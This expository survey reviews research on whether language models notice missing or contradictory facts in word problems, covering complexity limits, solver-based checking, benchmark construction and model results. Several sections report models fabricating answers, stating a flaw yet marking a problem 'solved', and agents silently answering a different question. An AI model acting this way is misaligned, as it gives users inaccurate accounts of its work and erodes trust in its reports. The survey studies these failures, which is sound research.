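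We can see why from a made-up problem, which combines any Diophantine equation P = 0 with a new unknown, t. The solver is told only that either t = 1 and every unknown in P equals 1, or t = 2 and P = 0, and must find t. One solution, with t = 1, is obvious. If P = 0 has no solution, 1 is the only possible answer, but if it has one, t could also be 2 and the problem is underdetermined. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a Diophantine equation has a solution. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of results from an OpenAI model, includes a proof that this is undecidable even for equations known in advance to have at most one solution.

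### What one forward pass can do

School word problems rarely need anything harder than backward search. This search is still an obstacle for a language model because it proceeds step by step, and the model has a fixed number of layers to process the prompt before it writes anything.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, set out the standard way to analyse this limit. One run of the model, called a forward pass, is equivalent to a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. (The equivalence assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision.)

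TC⁰ circuits appear unable to follow chains of any length in which each item points to the next. If they could, they could solve every problem in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. Most complexity theorists think they can't, but no one has proved it. The discoveries of 2026 haven't changed this, because the refuted hypothesis concerned exponential search. As of 7 October, *OpenAI Math* included a proof that random choices add nothing to the power of small-memory computation, but no proof that TC⁰ and L are different or equal.

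The limit applies to chains of unbounded length, and a fixed number of layers can still follow long chains. Suppose the first layer links each quantity to the one it depends on. The second layer can join these links in pairs to span two steps, the third can span four, and the eleventh can span 1,024. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a proof that depth growing with the logarithm of the input's size, as in this scheme, is necessary and sufficient for deciding whether points in a network are connected. A model with 32 layers therefore has ample depth for the school trip problem, so the theorem wouldn't explain a failure to notice that the number of guides is missing.

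Training may not produce anything so efficient, though. A 32-layer model that followed one link per layer could follow fewer than 32 links, because it needs some layers to interpret the words. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading language models judged connections in small networks almost perfectly, and others in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew.

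He and colleagues ran a cleaner test on small transformers, most of them with four layers. The models had to combine a sequence of 8 to 128 operations, such as rearrangements of five objects, into a single result. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation were right at every length. Models that had to answer immediately were accurate only on short sequences, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

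Written reasoning helps because the model runs another forward pass for each new token, and each pass can build on what the model has already written. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* cites a proof that T reasoning steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. For the school trip, a model could write first that the tickets depend on the pupils, then that the pupils depend on the guides, and finally that the number of guides isn't given.

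The reasoning has to be able to get longer as the problem grows. He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of passes is still equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Telling a model to write the single word "sufficient" or "insufficient" before solving would therefore not overcome the limit on long chains. They also prove that one pass is enough to read the answer from finished reasoning, so a probe that succeeds late in a trace may only be reading an answer the model has already worked out.

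### A prediction about distance

If models trace dependencies step by step, a probe applied at the end of the prompt should be less accurate when the missing fact is further from the target. The same probe should do better after the model has written out the intermediate steps, and should improve most when the missing fact is furthest away.

In a fair test, the solvable problems should also mention a quantity without giving its value. Otherwise a probe could identify the underdetermined problems by detecting such a quantity, at any distance and without following any chain. Suppose the school trip text also says that there are two drivers to each coach, which has no bearing on the cost. One version gives the number of guides but not the number of coaches, and the other gives the number of coaches but not the number of guides. Only the second leaves the cost open, because the £200 is for all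 the coaches together. The experimenter could increase the distance by adding more links between the guides and the cost, and remove irrelevant sentences to keep the length the same.

If accuracy fell with distance, the model might be tracing the chain step by step, but the decline could also occur because long chains are rare in training data. If accuracy stayed level, the model might be using something like the doubling scheme, or the probe might have found another shortcut. The theorems don't predict the distance at which a particular model should fail.

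Models' behaviour provides weak evidence of the effect. Li and colleagues asked models to choose the question whose answer would supply the missing information, and found that accuracy depended more on search depth in logic problems than in planning problems. They suggest that the models may work backwards in logic problems and do something else in planning problems. This result concerns the models' choices, not their activations.

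### Handing the check to a solver

A language model can also leave the check to other software. *VC Search* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced VCSearch, a method in which the model translates a word problem into variables and constraints and a program called Z3 tests them.

The model first drafts a complete translation. If Z3 finds a valid solution, the draft becomes the starting point. Otherwise the method keeps the list of variables and discards the constraints. It then takes variables one at a time from a queue and prompts the model to correct the constraints that involve each one and to add any that follow from common knowledge, such as that a number of items can't be negative. Z3 solves the old and new versions, and the model judges which is better. Any new variables join the end of the queue, and the process repeats until the queue is empty.

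Z3 then looks for a solution to the final version. If there is none, the method rejects the problem as contradictory. If there is one, Z3 adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again, and a second solution means that the problem is underdetermined. The added constraint has to exclude the target's value, not just the full set of values, to test whether the question asked has a single answer. Otherwise the method would reject the school trip problem just because the number of drivers is unknown.

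Tian and colleagues tested the method on 2,914 problems with a missing fact. They made these problems by replacing a number with a vague word such as "some". The table compares the method with two simpler approaches: asking the model to reason step by step, and asking it to translate the problem in one go. The last column covers solvable problems, some with distracting material added.

| Model | Rejected, step by step | Rejected, one-go translation | Rejected, VCSearch | Solvable problems VCSearch got right |
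|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 41% | 61% | 81% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72% | 62% | 93% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 67% | 41% | 87% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 50% | 21% | 62% | 35% |

The rejection rates are less impressive given the last column, because a poor translation can also lead to a rejection. When Tian and colleagues removed the initial draft from the 7B version, it rejected 90% of all unsolvable problems, including contradictory ones, but answered only 23% of the solvable ones correctly. The full method rejected 75% of the unsolvable problems and answered 78% of the solvable ones correctly. It is also slower than the simpler approaches, and it rejects problems that it can't express in Z3's language, some of which may be solvable.

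Translation can also hide missing information. The DeepSeek model tended to give missing quantities a starting value such as 0, so Z3 received a complete problem and couldn't detect the gap. The paper's own sample prompt encodes a 150% increase as 0.5 instead of 1.5. That problem is contradictory either way, but the same error in a solvable problem would produce a wrong answer. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones presumably translate better. But Z3 can check only the constraints it receives, and when it does detect missing information, that doesn't show that the language model noticed it.

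## Making test problems by removing a fact

To test whether a model detects missing information, an experimenter needs problems that she knows are missing a fact. She also needs the complete version of each problem, because a model that can't do the mathematics may give a wrong answer whether or not it detected the gap. If the model solves the complete version, the mathematics isn't the obstacle.

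*Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics questions, takes its unanswerable questions from submissions that its reviewers rejected as flawed. These contain real mistakes by people trying to write hard problems, which artificial edits may not reproduce. But the flawed questions aren't paired with corrected versions, so when a model confidently answers one, we can't tell whether it would have solved the problem without the flaw.

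Most researchers therefore start with a solvable problem and make it unsolvable. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) did this with 150 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and kept each original for comparison. Later datasets are much larger, so their makers have had to automate this step.

### Deleting a sentence or blurring a number

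Qiu and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Split the problem into sentences.
2. List the sentences that contain a digit and aren't questions.
3. Delete one of them at random.
4. Ask a language model whether the rest is solvable.

If the model replies that the shortened problem can't be solved, the procedure labels the deleted sentence essential and adds the shortened problem to the dataset. Otherwise it labels the sentence redundant. Qiu and colleagues applied this procedure to GSM8K's test problems and obtained 865 problems with a missing fact.

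Deleting a whole sentence can remove too much. In the James problem, one sentence gives the number of sprints, the number of sessions and the length of a sprint. Without it, only "How many metres does he run in a week?" remains, and information is obviously missing. The procedure also never deletes a fact written entirely in words, such as "Ben has twice as many".

Tian and colleagues make a smaller change in their dataset, PMC, by replacing one number with a vague word. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes 2 × 9 = $18. (The paper mistakenly prints $14.) In the altered version, she eats "some" eggs instead of three. If she eats e eggs, she makes 2 × (12 − e) dollars, which could be $18, $20 or several other amounts.

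Two language models then look for a valid solution to the altered problem. If either finds one, the procedure edits the problem again. PMC also has 2,113 contradictory problems, including one in which Janet gives away ten eggs when she has only nine left.

### Letting a model choose the edit

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, applied the idea to competition mathematics. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini a list of five possible edits and let it choose the most suitable one for each problem, or decline if every edit would be too obvious. They called the resulting dataset SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math.

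| Edit | Example | Resulting defect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a key fact | A list of consecutive numbers no longer has to start at 1 | Underdetermined |
| Make a key fact vague | "The set 1 to 2015" becomes "some positive integers" | Underdetermined |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A sequence that goes up in threes from 1 has to include 3n − 1, which it never reaches | Contradictory |
| Ask about something absent | The text gives one angle between a clock's hands, and the question asks for "the previous angle" | Undefined target |
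| Delete the question | The text describes five consecutive integers and stops | No target |

Only the first two edits leave a fact missing, so a model's overall score on SUM doesn't measure how well it detects missing facts.

The example of the consecutive numbers shows how much a few words can matter. Somebody writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some point on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must have been 1 to 69, and the erased number was 7. If the list can start at any positive number, four lists fit:

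| Numbers on the board | Number erased |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

In the paper, one model assumes that there were 18 numbers and gives the answer 37. Another, trained on SUM, correctly abstains, but its reason, that infinitely many combinations would fit, is wrong.

In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) began with 313 solvable problems from school, university and competition sources. GPT-4o picked out one to three necessary conditions in each problem. For each condition, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one version of the problem without it and another that contradicted it. The two models then checked whether each version changed only one condition and was unsolvable. People with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering reviewed the versions that passed.

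| | Condition removed | Contradiction added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 wrote | 853 | 853 | 1,706 |
| The models approved | 695 | 680 | 1,375 |
| The reviewers kept | 537 | 565 | 1,102 |

The reviewers also graded how hard each defect was to see. Of the 537 problems with a missing condition, they judged that 302 required step-by-step reasoning to find the gap and that it was obvious in the other 235. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) likewise has a model rewrite competition problems, but it only inserts contradictions, so its mathematics problems can't test whether a model notices a missing fact.

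### Cutting a tree of prices

Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, avoids the need for a judge by generating problems whose structure is known from the start. Each problem is a tree of prices. The tree's nodes are dishes, and each edge is a linear relation between the prices of two dishes. One more node, the root, is the starting point, and an edge from the root to a dish states that dish's price outright. Here is the paper's example:

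- A burger costs $14.
- Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers.
- Three pies cost $12 less than three burgers.
- A sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs.

The question is how much a sandwich costs. The path from the root to the sandwich goes through the burger and the egg. Let b, e and s be the prices of a burger, a scrambled egg and a sandwich. Then b = 14, so 3e = 2 × 14 − 4 = 24 and e = 8, which gives s = 3 × 8 − 13 = 11. The pie is on a side branch, so its price isn't needed.

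The program makes the problem underdetermined by deleting one edge on the path to the target. If it deletes the relation between eggs and burgers, all we know about the sandwich is that s = 3e − 13.

Such a cut always leaves the target undetermined, because any price for the sandwich is consistent with the remaining facts. We can start from any price and use each remaining relation to find the price of the next dish. A tree has no loops, so only one route leads to each dish and we can't get two different prices for it. The cut also stops us from reaching any dish with a stated price, which could have contradicted our choice.

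The program draws every price from the whole numbers from 5 to 15, though this range isn't in the text. A reader who knew the range would still have four possible prices for the sandwich, because e could be 6, 7, 8 or 9, making s 5, 8, 11 or 14. In a few other problems, knowing the range would be enough to find the answer. If a pie and a cake cost $30 together, for example, each would have to cost $15.

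The experimenter can set the target's depth (its number of steps from the root) and choose where to make the cut. She can also add dishes that don't affect the answer, or replace short names such as "a burger" with longer ones such as "a burger at Bistro Nice". Because the program can generate new problems without limit, a model can't have memorised their answers. With a GSM8K problem, a model may fill the gap with a number it memorised from the original.

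### How models did on the cut problems

Ouyang tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 500 cut problems at each depth, prompting them to answer "unknown" if the facts were insufficient. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. "With examples" means the prompt also contained three solvable and three cut problems with their solutions.

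| Model | Depth | Fabricated | Fabricated, with examples | Solved the complete version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 12% | 18% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 18% | 29% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 47% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 64% | 51% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 2 | 44% | 3% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 4 | 25% | 2% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 19% | 4% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 8 | 26% | 3% | 100% |

An earlier version of Ouyang's paper, based on 100 problems at each depth, gave similar figures. GPT-4o fabricated on 14% of problems at depth 2 and 61% at depth 8, and o3-mini fabricated on 42% at depth 2.

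At depth 8, GPT-4o solved 84% of the complete problems but recognised that a fact was missing in only 36% of the cut ones, so weak arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. In one of its fabricated answers, it confuses the price of a fruit tart at one restaurant with the price at another. That mistake takes the place of the missing fact, and the rest of the calculation follows from it. Because the model misread the facts, it may never have reached a gap that it could notice.

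GPT-4o did worse as the problems got deeper, while o3-mini did worst on the shallowest ones. Ouyang checked 20 of o3-mini's fabricated answers at depth 2, and in all of them the model had assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one, a pizza and three lasagnas cost $48 at Taste Good Cuisine. The model worked out that a pizza costs $15 at Urban Plate, assumed the same price at Taste Good Cuisine, and concluded that a lasagna there costs $11. But according to the text, a lasagna costs $6 at Urban Plate, which contradicts the assumption.

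In another reply, o3-mini detects that the problem is underdetermined, writing that it has three unknowns and only two equations, but still makes the same kind of assumption. The examples in the prompt nearly eliminated o3-mini's fabrications, probably because they showed that "unknown" was an acceptable answer. The examples didn't consistently help GPT-4o.

The position of the cut also mattered, but difficulty didn't simply increase with distance from the target. With the target at depth 8, GPT-4o fabricated on more than 60% of problems when the cut was three to six steps away, and on fewer than half when it was one, two or seven steps away. A cut seven steps away deletes the sentence that states the first price outright, which may make the gap easier to notice.

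Ouyang's scoring probably overstates fabrication somewhat. A reply counts as an abstention only if the word "unknown" appears after its last use of "answer", so a reply that concluded "the price cannot be determined" would count as a fabrication. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Wrong labels

In TreeCut, the way a problem is constructed determines whether it has an answer. The other methods require checking whether a problem still has an answer after a fact is deleted or changed. It can still have one if the deleted fact follows from the others. For example, if a class has 30 pupils, of whom 12 are boys and 18 are girls, we can recover any one of those numbers from the other two. A problem can also remain answerable because the reader already knows the deleted fact, such as that a week has seven days.

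Removing a fact sometimes changes a problem's answer instead of leaving it without one. Xue and colleagues told their reviewers to watch for this in questions about a maximum. If removing a condition lets the quantity grow without limit, they count "infinity" as an answer and reject the problem, unless the question asks for the largest real number. Another dataset could reasonably use a different rule.

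Models miss many of these cases. The reviewers for *ReliableMath* rejected 273 of the 1,375 problems that the models had approved (about 20%), including 23% of those with a condition removed and 17% of those with a contradiction added. Some of the rejected problems were still solvable, while others had the wrong thing changed or no longer made sense as mathematics. The reviewers saw the model's explanation of the defect and didn't have to solve the problem themselves, so they may have missed errors too.

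For SUM, two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems. They judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. They agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which suggests that competition problems are hard to judge.

If 13% of a dataset's "unsolvable" problems have answers, a model that solves those problems correctly will appear to fabricate answers 13% of the time. These labeling errors also affect probes, which learn from the labels. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from SUM, so at the error rate in the sample, about 260 of the 2,000 unsolvable problems would have been mislabeled.

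Automatic checks can also bias the selection of problems. When a judging model invents a missing number and "solves" an underdetermined problem, Qiu and colleagues' procedure labels the deleted sentence redundant, and Tian and colleagues' procedure edits the problem again. Both procedures therefore tend to exclude gaps that the judge misses. The gaps that remain may be easier to detect than missing information usually is, especially for models similar to the judge.

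### Cues that give the answer away

Even with perfect labels, a classifier may be able to separate solvable from underdetermined problems without checking whether the facts suffice. Deleting a sentence makes the text shorter and usually removes a number. In PMC, the word "some" often appears where the fact was removed. A deletion can also leave a phrase that refers to something no longer in the text. In one problem from Qiu and colleagues, the solver must divide "the same integer" by 3 and by 5 and add the remainders. No integer has been mentioned earlier, so a reader can tell without doing any mathematics that a sentence is missing.

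TreeCut has a subtler cue in the number of facts. A complete problem has as many facts as dishes, because each dish joins the tree by one edge, and a cut problem has one fact fewer. The burger problem has four dishes, with four facts before the cut and three after it. A probe could separate the two versions perfectly by comparing these counts, even though counting constraints is not a reliable test in general.

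Dividing problems at random between training and test sets can create another shortcut. *ReliableMath* has about three and a half unsolvable versions of each solvable problem, so some versions of the blackboard problem could end up in the training set and others in the test set. A probe might then learn only that problems about blackboards are usually unsolvable, which would be right for most of the versions in the test set.

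To prevent this, she should put every version of a problem on the same side of the training/test split. Xiros and colleagues, who used *ReliableMath*, tested their probes on held-out problems, but this is a safeguard only if each original is held out together with all its variants. Near-duplicates can cause the same trouble. When Xue and colleagues trained their own models, they removed the roughly 10% of training problems that most resembled a test problem.

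Because 78% of the problems in *ReliableMath* are unsolvable, a classifier that always predicts "unsolvable" is 78% accurate. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every problem the same score. But a high AUROC doesn't rule out other shortcuts, since a probe that detects the word "some" can rank problems very well. A baseline that uses only word counts can show how well vocabulary alone predicts whether a problem is solvable.

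### Four versions of one problem

A stronger test makes several changes to the same problem, only one of which leaves the answer open. Suppose we add a fact to the burger problem: a cake costs $2 more than a pie. There are now five dishes and five facts, and a sandwich still costs $11. We can then make four versions:

| Change | In the burger problem | Price of a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a needed fact | Delete the relation between eggs and burgers | Undetermined |
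| Remove a redundant fact | Delete the relation between pies and burgers | $11 |
| Reword a fact | "Two burgers cost $4 more than three eggs" | $11 |
| Add an irrelevant fact | "A coffee costs $3" | $11 |

Here a redundant fact is one that this question doesn't need. Both deletions leave five dishes and four facts, and both leave some dishes without a price. Only one leaves the sandwich without a price, so comparing the two versions separates missing information that matters to the question from missing information in general.

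Suppose a probe gives the original problem a score of 0.2, the version without the needed fact 0.9 and the version without the redundant fact 0.85. The probe is responding mostly to the deletion, because it gives the last two versions similar scores even though the last one is still solvable. If we compared only the first two scores, the probe would seem to detect underdetermined problems.

The reworded version tests whether editing alone makes the detector respond. This matters most for well-known problems, because a model may react to any change in a text it has seen many times. The version with the irrelevant fact about the coffee tests the effect of extra length and extra numbers. We can also add that fact to the version that lacks the needed one. The text then has five facts again, but the price of the sandwich is still undetermined, so a good detector should still respond.

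A probe could pass all these tests and still use a shortcut. After we delete the relation between eggs and burgers, eggs appear only in the fact about the sandwich. The probe might just detect whether the dish mentioned alongside the target appears anywhere else. This shortcut would fail on a longer path with the cut further from the target, provided the experimenter varies the position of the cut.

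Ouyang gave GPT-4o problems with a fact removed, both with and without two extra dishes that were irrelevant to the question. GPT-4o fabricated more often with the extra dishes at every depth from 4 to 8, and longer dish names had the same effect. These results show that clutter makes a missing fact harder to report. They don't show whether clutter also causes false alarms, because neither comparison included complete problems.

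Tian and colleagues tested their VCSearch method on problems with missing facts and on solvable ones with irrelevant facts added. With the smallest model, it solved 21% of ordinary GSM8K problems and 12% of those with irrelevant facts. With the 7B model, it solved 68% and 75%. These are averages for separate datasets, so the differences may come from the choice of problems.

Qiu and colleagues' procedure also produces the problems needed for the most useful comparison. Whenever it labels a sentence redundant, it has already made a shortened problem that should still be solvable. A researcher could match these problems with ones from the same source that lost an essential sentence, but would first have to check the labels, because some "redundant" sentences will contain needed facts whose absence the judge missed.

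## What models say when a fact is missing

The best models of late 2026 reject most engineering problems that have no solution, and they have often detected the flaw even in those they fail to reject. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, gave 14 models 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems. The flawed version in each pair changes a single value or assumption to make the situation physically impossible. For every graded answer, two independent numerical methods had to agree to within one part in a million.

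The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer. The results show how often models report a flaw they have detected, but they are only indirect evidence about missing facts because the flaws in these pairs are contradictions and impossibilities.

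### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and two heavy loads make its left end lift by 3.49 millimetres. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the left end moving down by 2.84 millimetres. Four models replied to the flawed version in four different ways:

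- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose "cannot solve" and explained that the end should lift by about 3.49 millimetres.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, ignored the gauge, calculated the answers for a lifted beam and chose "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its calculation on the reading without questioning it.

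GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the 25 separate solvable problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16) but rejected fewer of the flawed ones (seven versus 28).

The solvable versions also showed that one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rejected problems for the wrong reason. It rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 solvable ones, each time mentioning only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times and named the actual flaw in 275 of those cases.

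Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would record a solved problem. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer. Eight of the 12 replies concerned the beam and its gauge, where it is natural to ignore one suspicious reading. Opus 4.8's replies were less careful. Eight of those that failed to reject a problem stated the flaw, but five of these eight still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

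The same three recent models did worse on 20 simpler pairs, in which missing data was one of five kinds of defect. They failed to reject the flawed problem in 23 of 60 replies, and only 11 of those 23 stated the flaw. One possible reason is that contradictions tend to appear during the calculation. A model that works out how far the beam lifts gets a number that conflicts with the gauge reading. A missing value causes no such conflict once the model has filled it in. But the totals combine missing data with the four other defects, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

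### What a warning changes

Yang and Wang also repeated nine of the pairs with a prompt that told models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed". Opus 5 went from three rejections to nine, Opus 4.8 from one to nine, and Sonnet 5 from none to eight. But five models also began to reject some of the solvable problems, and GPT-5.5 got both halves right in only four pairs, down from seven.

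A later experiment left out the instruction to check and changed only the answer form. The new form let models choose "solved" or "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares results from this form with a new run of the original one.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" form | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" form | Solvable problems solved, "cannot solve" form | Solvable problems solved, "flawed" form |
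|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

"Cannot solve" sounds like an admission of weakness, whereas "flawed" puts the fault in the problem, so the new word may have made models more likely to report flaws they had already detected. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 usually hadn't mentioned the flaw under the original form. Being asked for a defect may also make models look for one. Although the new form improved the reporting of flaws, three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable problems with it.

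The table also shows that a single run can be unreliable. In three earlier runs with the same prompt, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems, but in the fresh run it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies that much between runs.

### Flawed research questions

Some of the 99 refusal questions in *Soohak* are underdetermined because they lack an assumption or have more than one answer, while others contain contradictions. A reply is correct only if it identifies the problem with the question, so a refusal that doesn't explain the problem scores nothing. Each model had three attempts at each question.

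| Model | Correct, average over attempts | Correct in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3% | 5% |

No model averaged above 50%. The gap between the columns shows that the same model often found the flaw in one attempt and missed it in another, so it failed some questions it could diagnose.

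More computation helped with the benchmark's hard solvable problems but not with the flawed ones. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned for longer, the share of hard problems it solved at least once rose from 19% to 30%, while its score on the refusal questions fell from 61% to 56%. Larger models weren't reliably better at the flawed questions either. In one series of Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version diagnosed 24% of them at least once, and the 235-billion-parameter version diagnosed 5%. These models are all older than the best ones Yang and Wang tested, so their scores are weak evidence of the current limit.

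### When the model is an agent

A missing fact has a different effect when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes the goal, some context or a constraint from an agent's instructions. In 80% of runs without the goal, agents left the task unfinished but broke no rules. Without a constraint, they usually carried on. In one task that involved creating a storage bucket, agents finished the job but broke the missing constraint in 49 of 60 runs, and none of the 60 succeeded.

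An agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given, but the contrast suggests that a missing goal is much easier to notice than a missing constraint, because a task without the constraint still looks complete.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on vague queries. The agents could produce a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the one the user had in mind, usually without indicating that information was missing. The citations might make this harder to notice, since every source could be real and relevant to the question the agent chose.

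Users also have difficulty catching these assumptions because, according to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), they rarely know which facts the model lacks. In a long conversation, an assumption made in an early turn affects every later turn and may become visible only in the final answer, if at all.

Developers report some progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts with missing context, compared with 80.8% for the previous best model, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It reports that this model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, but also abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. These results are compatible, because a model may become better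 at noticing a missing document while becoming more willing to guess at a fact.

### The reasoning models of 2025

Failures in the first widely used reasoning models prompted much of this work. Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, then checked by hand that the results were unsolvable. They measured how many tokens each model wrote and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model abstained. The last three models in the table are reasoning models.

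| Model | Tokens on intact problems | Tokens on altered problems | Abstained on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Each reasoning model wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing, yet DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini seldom abstained. Fan and colleagues conclude that models not specially trained to reason handle missing facts better. The table only partly supports this, because o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model.

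Fan and colleagues split each reasoning trace into steps at the blank lines and asked GPT-4o whether each step expressed doubt that the problem was solvable. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the altered problems, so the model's failures didn't come from overlooking the missing fact. The doubt first appeared, on average, at the second step, while the traces averaged 54 steps. After that, the models typically reread the question, proposed an assumption, doubted it and started again. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B, expressed doubt in nearly every trace.

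These figures cover only altered problems, so some of the doubts counted might also have appeared in responses to solvable ones. Liu and colleagues trained probes on activations and likewise argue that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems internally but don't flag them in their output.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from training that rewards correct answers without limiting the length of the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. It then wrote longer replies to school problems and abstained less often. Fifty examples are unlikely to have changed its mathematical ability much, so it had probably learned to keep reasoning instead of abstaining. Training can also make models abstain more often, as in *Pause or Fabricate?* and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks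 in Reasoning Models* (2026).

*AbstentionBench*, a broader survey by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on 20 datasets and also found that training for reasoning reduced abstention, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. But the benchmark also covers false premises, outdated information and questions with no known answer, so a model's overall score could fall even if it got better at detecting missing facts.

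### Choosing the right question

A model that abstains may still be unable to identify which fact is missing. Li and colleagues designed *QuestBench* to test this ability. They treat a problem as a set of variables linked by constraints, with some values given, and call it underspecified if the constraints and given values don't determine the value the problem asks for.

A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target. In the problem about Janet's eggs, x₀, the number she started with, is sufficient by itself. Every underspecified problem in *QuestBench* has a sufficient set with just one variable, so one good question is enough. The model chooses from a list of questions that also includes the option of asking nothing.

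The benchmark has three kinds of problem. In the logic problems, the model must decide whether an imaginary person, Alice, has some property. For example, if the problem states that Alice is pleasant if and only if she is kind, asking whether she is kind would settle whether she is pleasant. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange blocks when the starting arrangement is only partly known. The mathematics problems come from GSM8K and are written in words or as equations. The table shows how often models picked a correct question when given no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

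| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics, equations | Mathematics, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

An ordinary search program that looked up to ten steps ahead got 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems right, so questions that are impossible to find don't explain the models' low scores.

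Li and colleagues also checked whether models failed simply because the underlying problem was too hard, by keeping only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. On these problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing which question to ask stayed at 27.4% in logic and rose to only 33.4% in planning. A model can evidently use a fact to solve a problem without being able to tell that it is the one missing.

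The multiple-choice format gives a model a hint it wouldn't normally have, because a list of possible questions suggests that something may be missing. Li and colleagues therefore tested detection separately. They mixed complete and underspecified problems and asked models either to solve each one or to answer "not sure". They scored the replies by F1, which is high only if a model answers "not sure" on most of the underspecified problems and on few of the complete ones.

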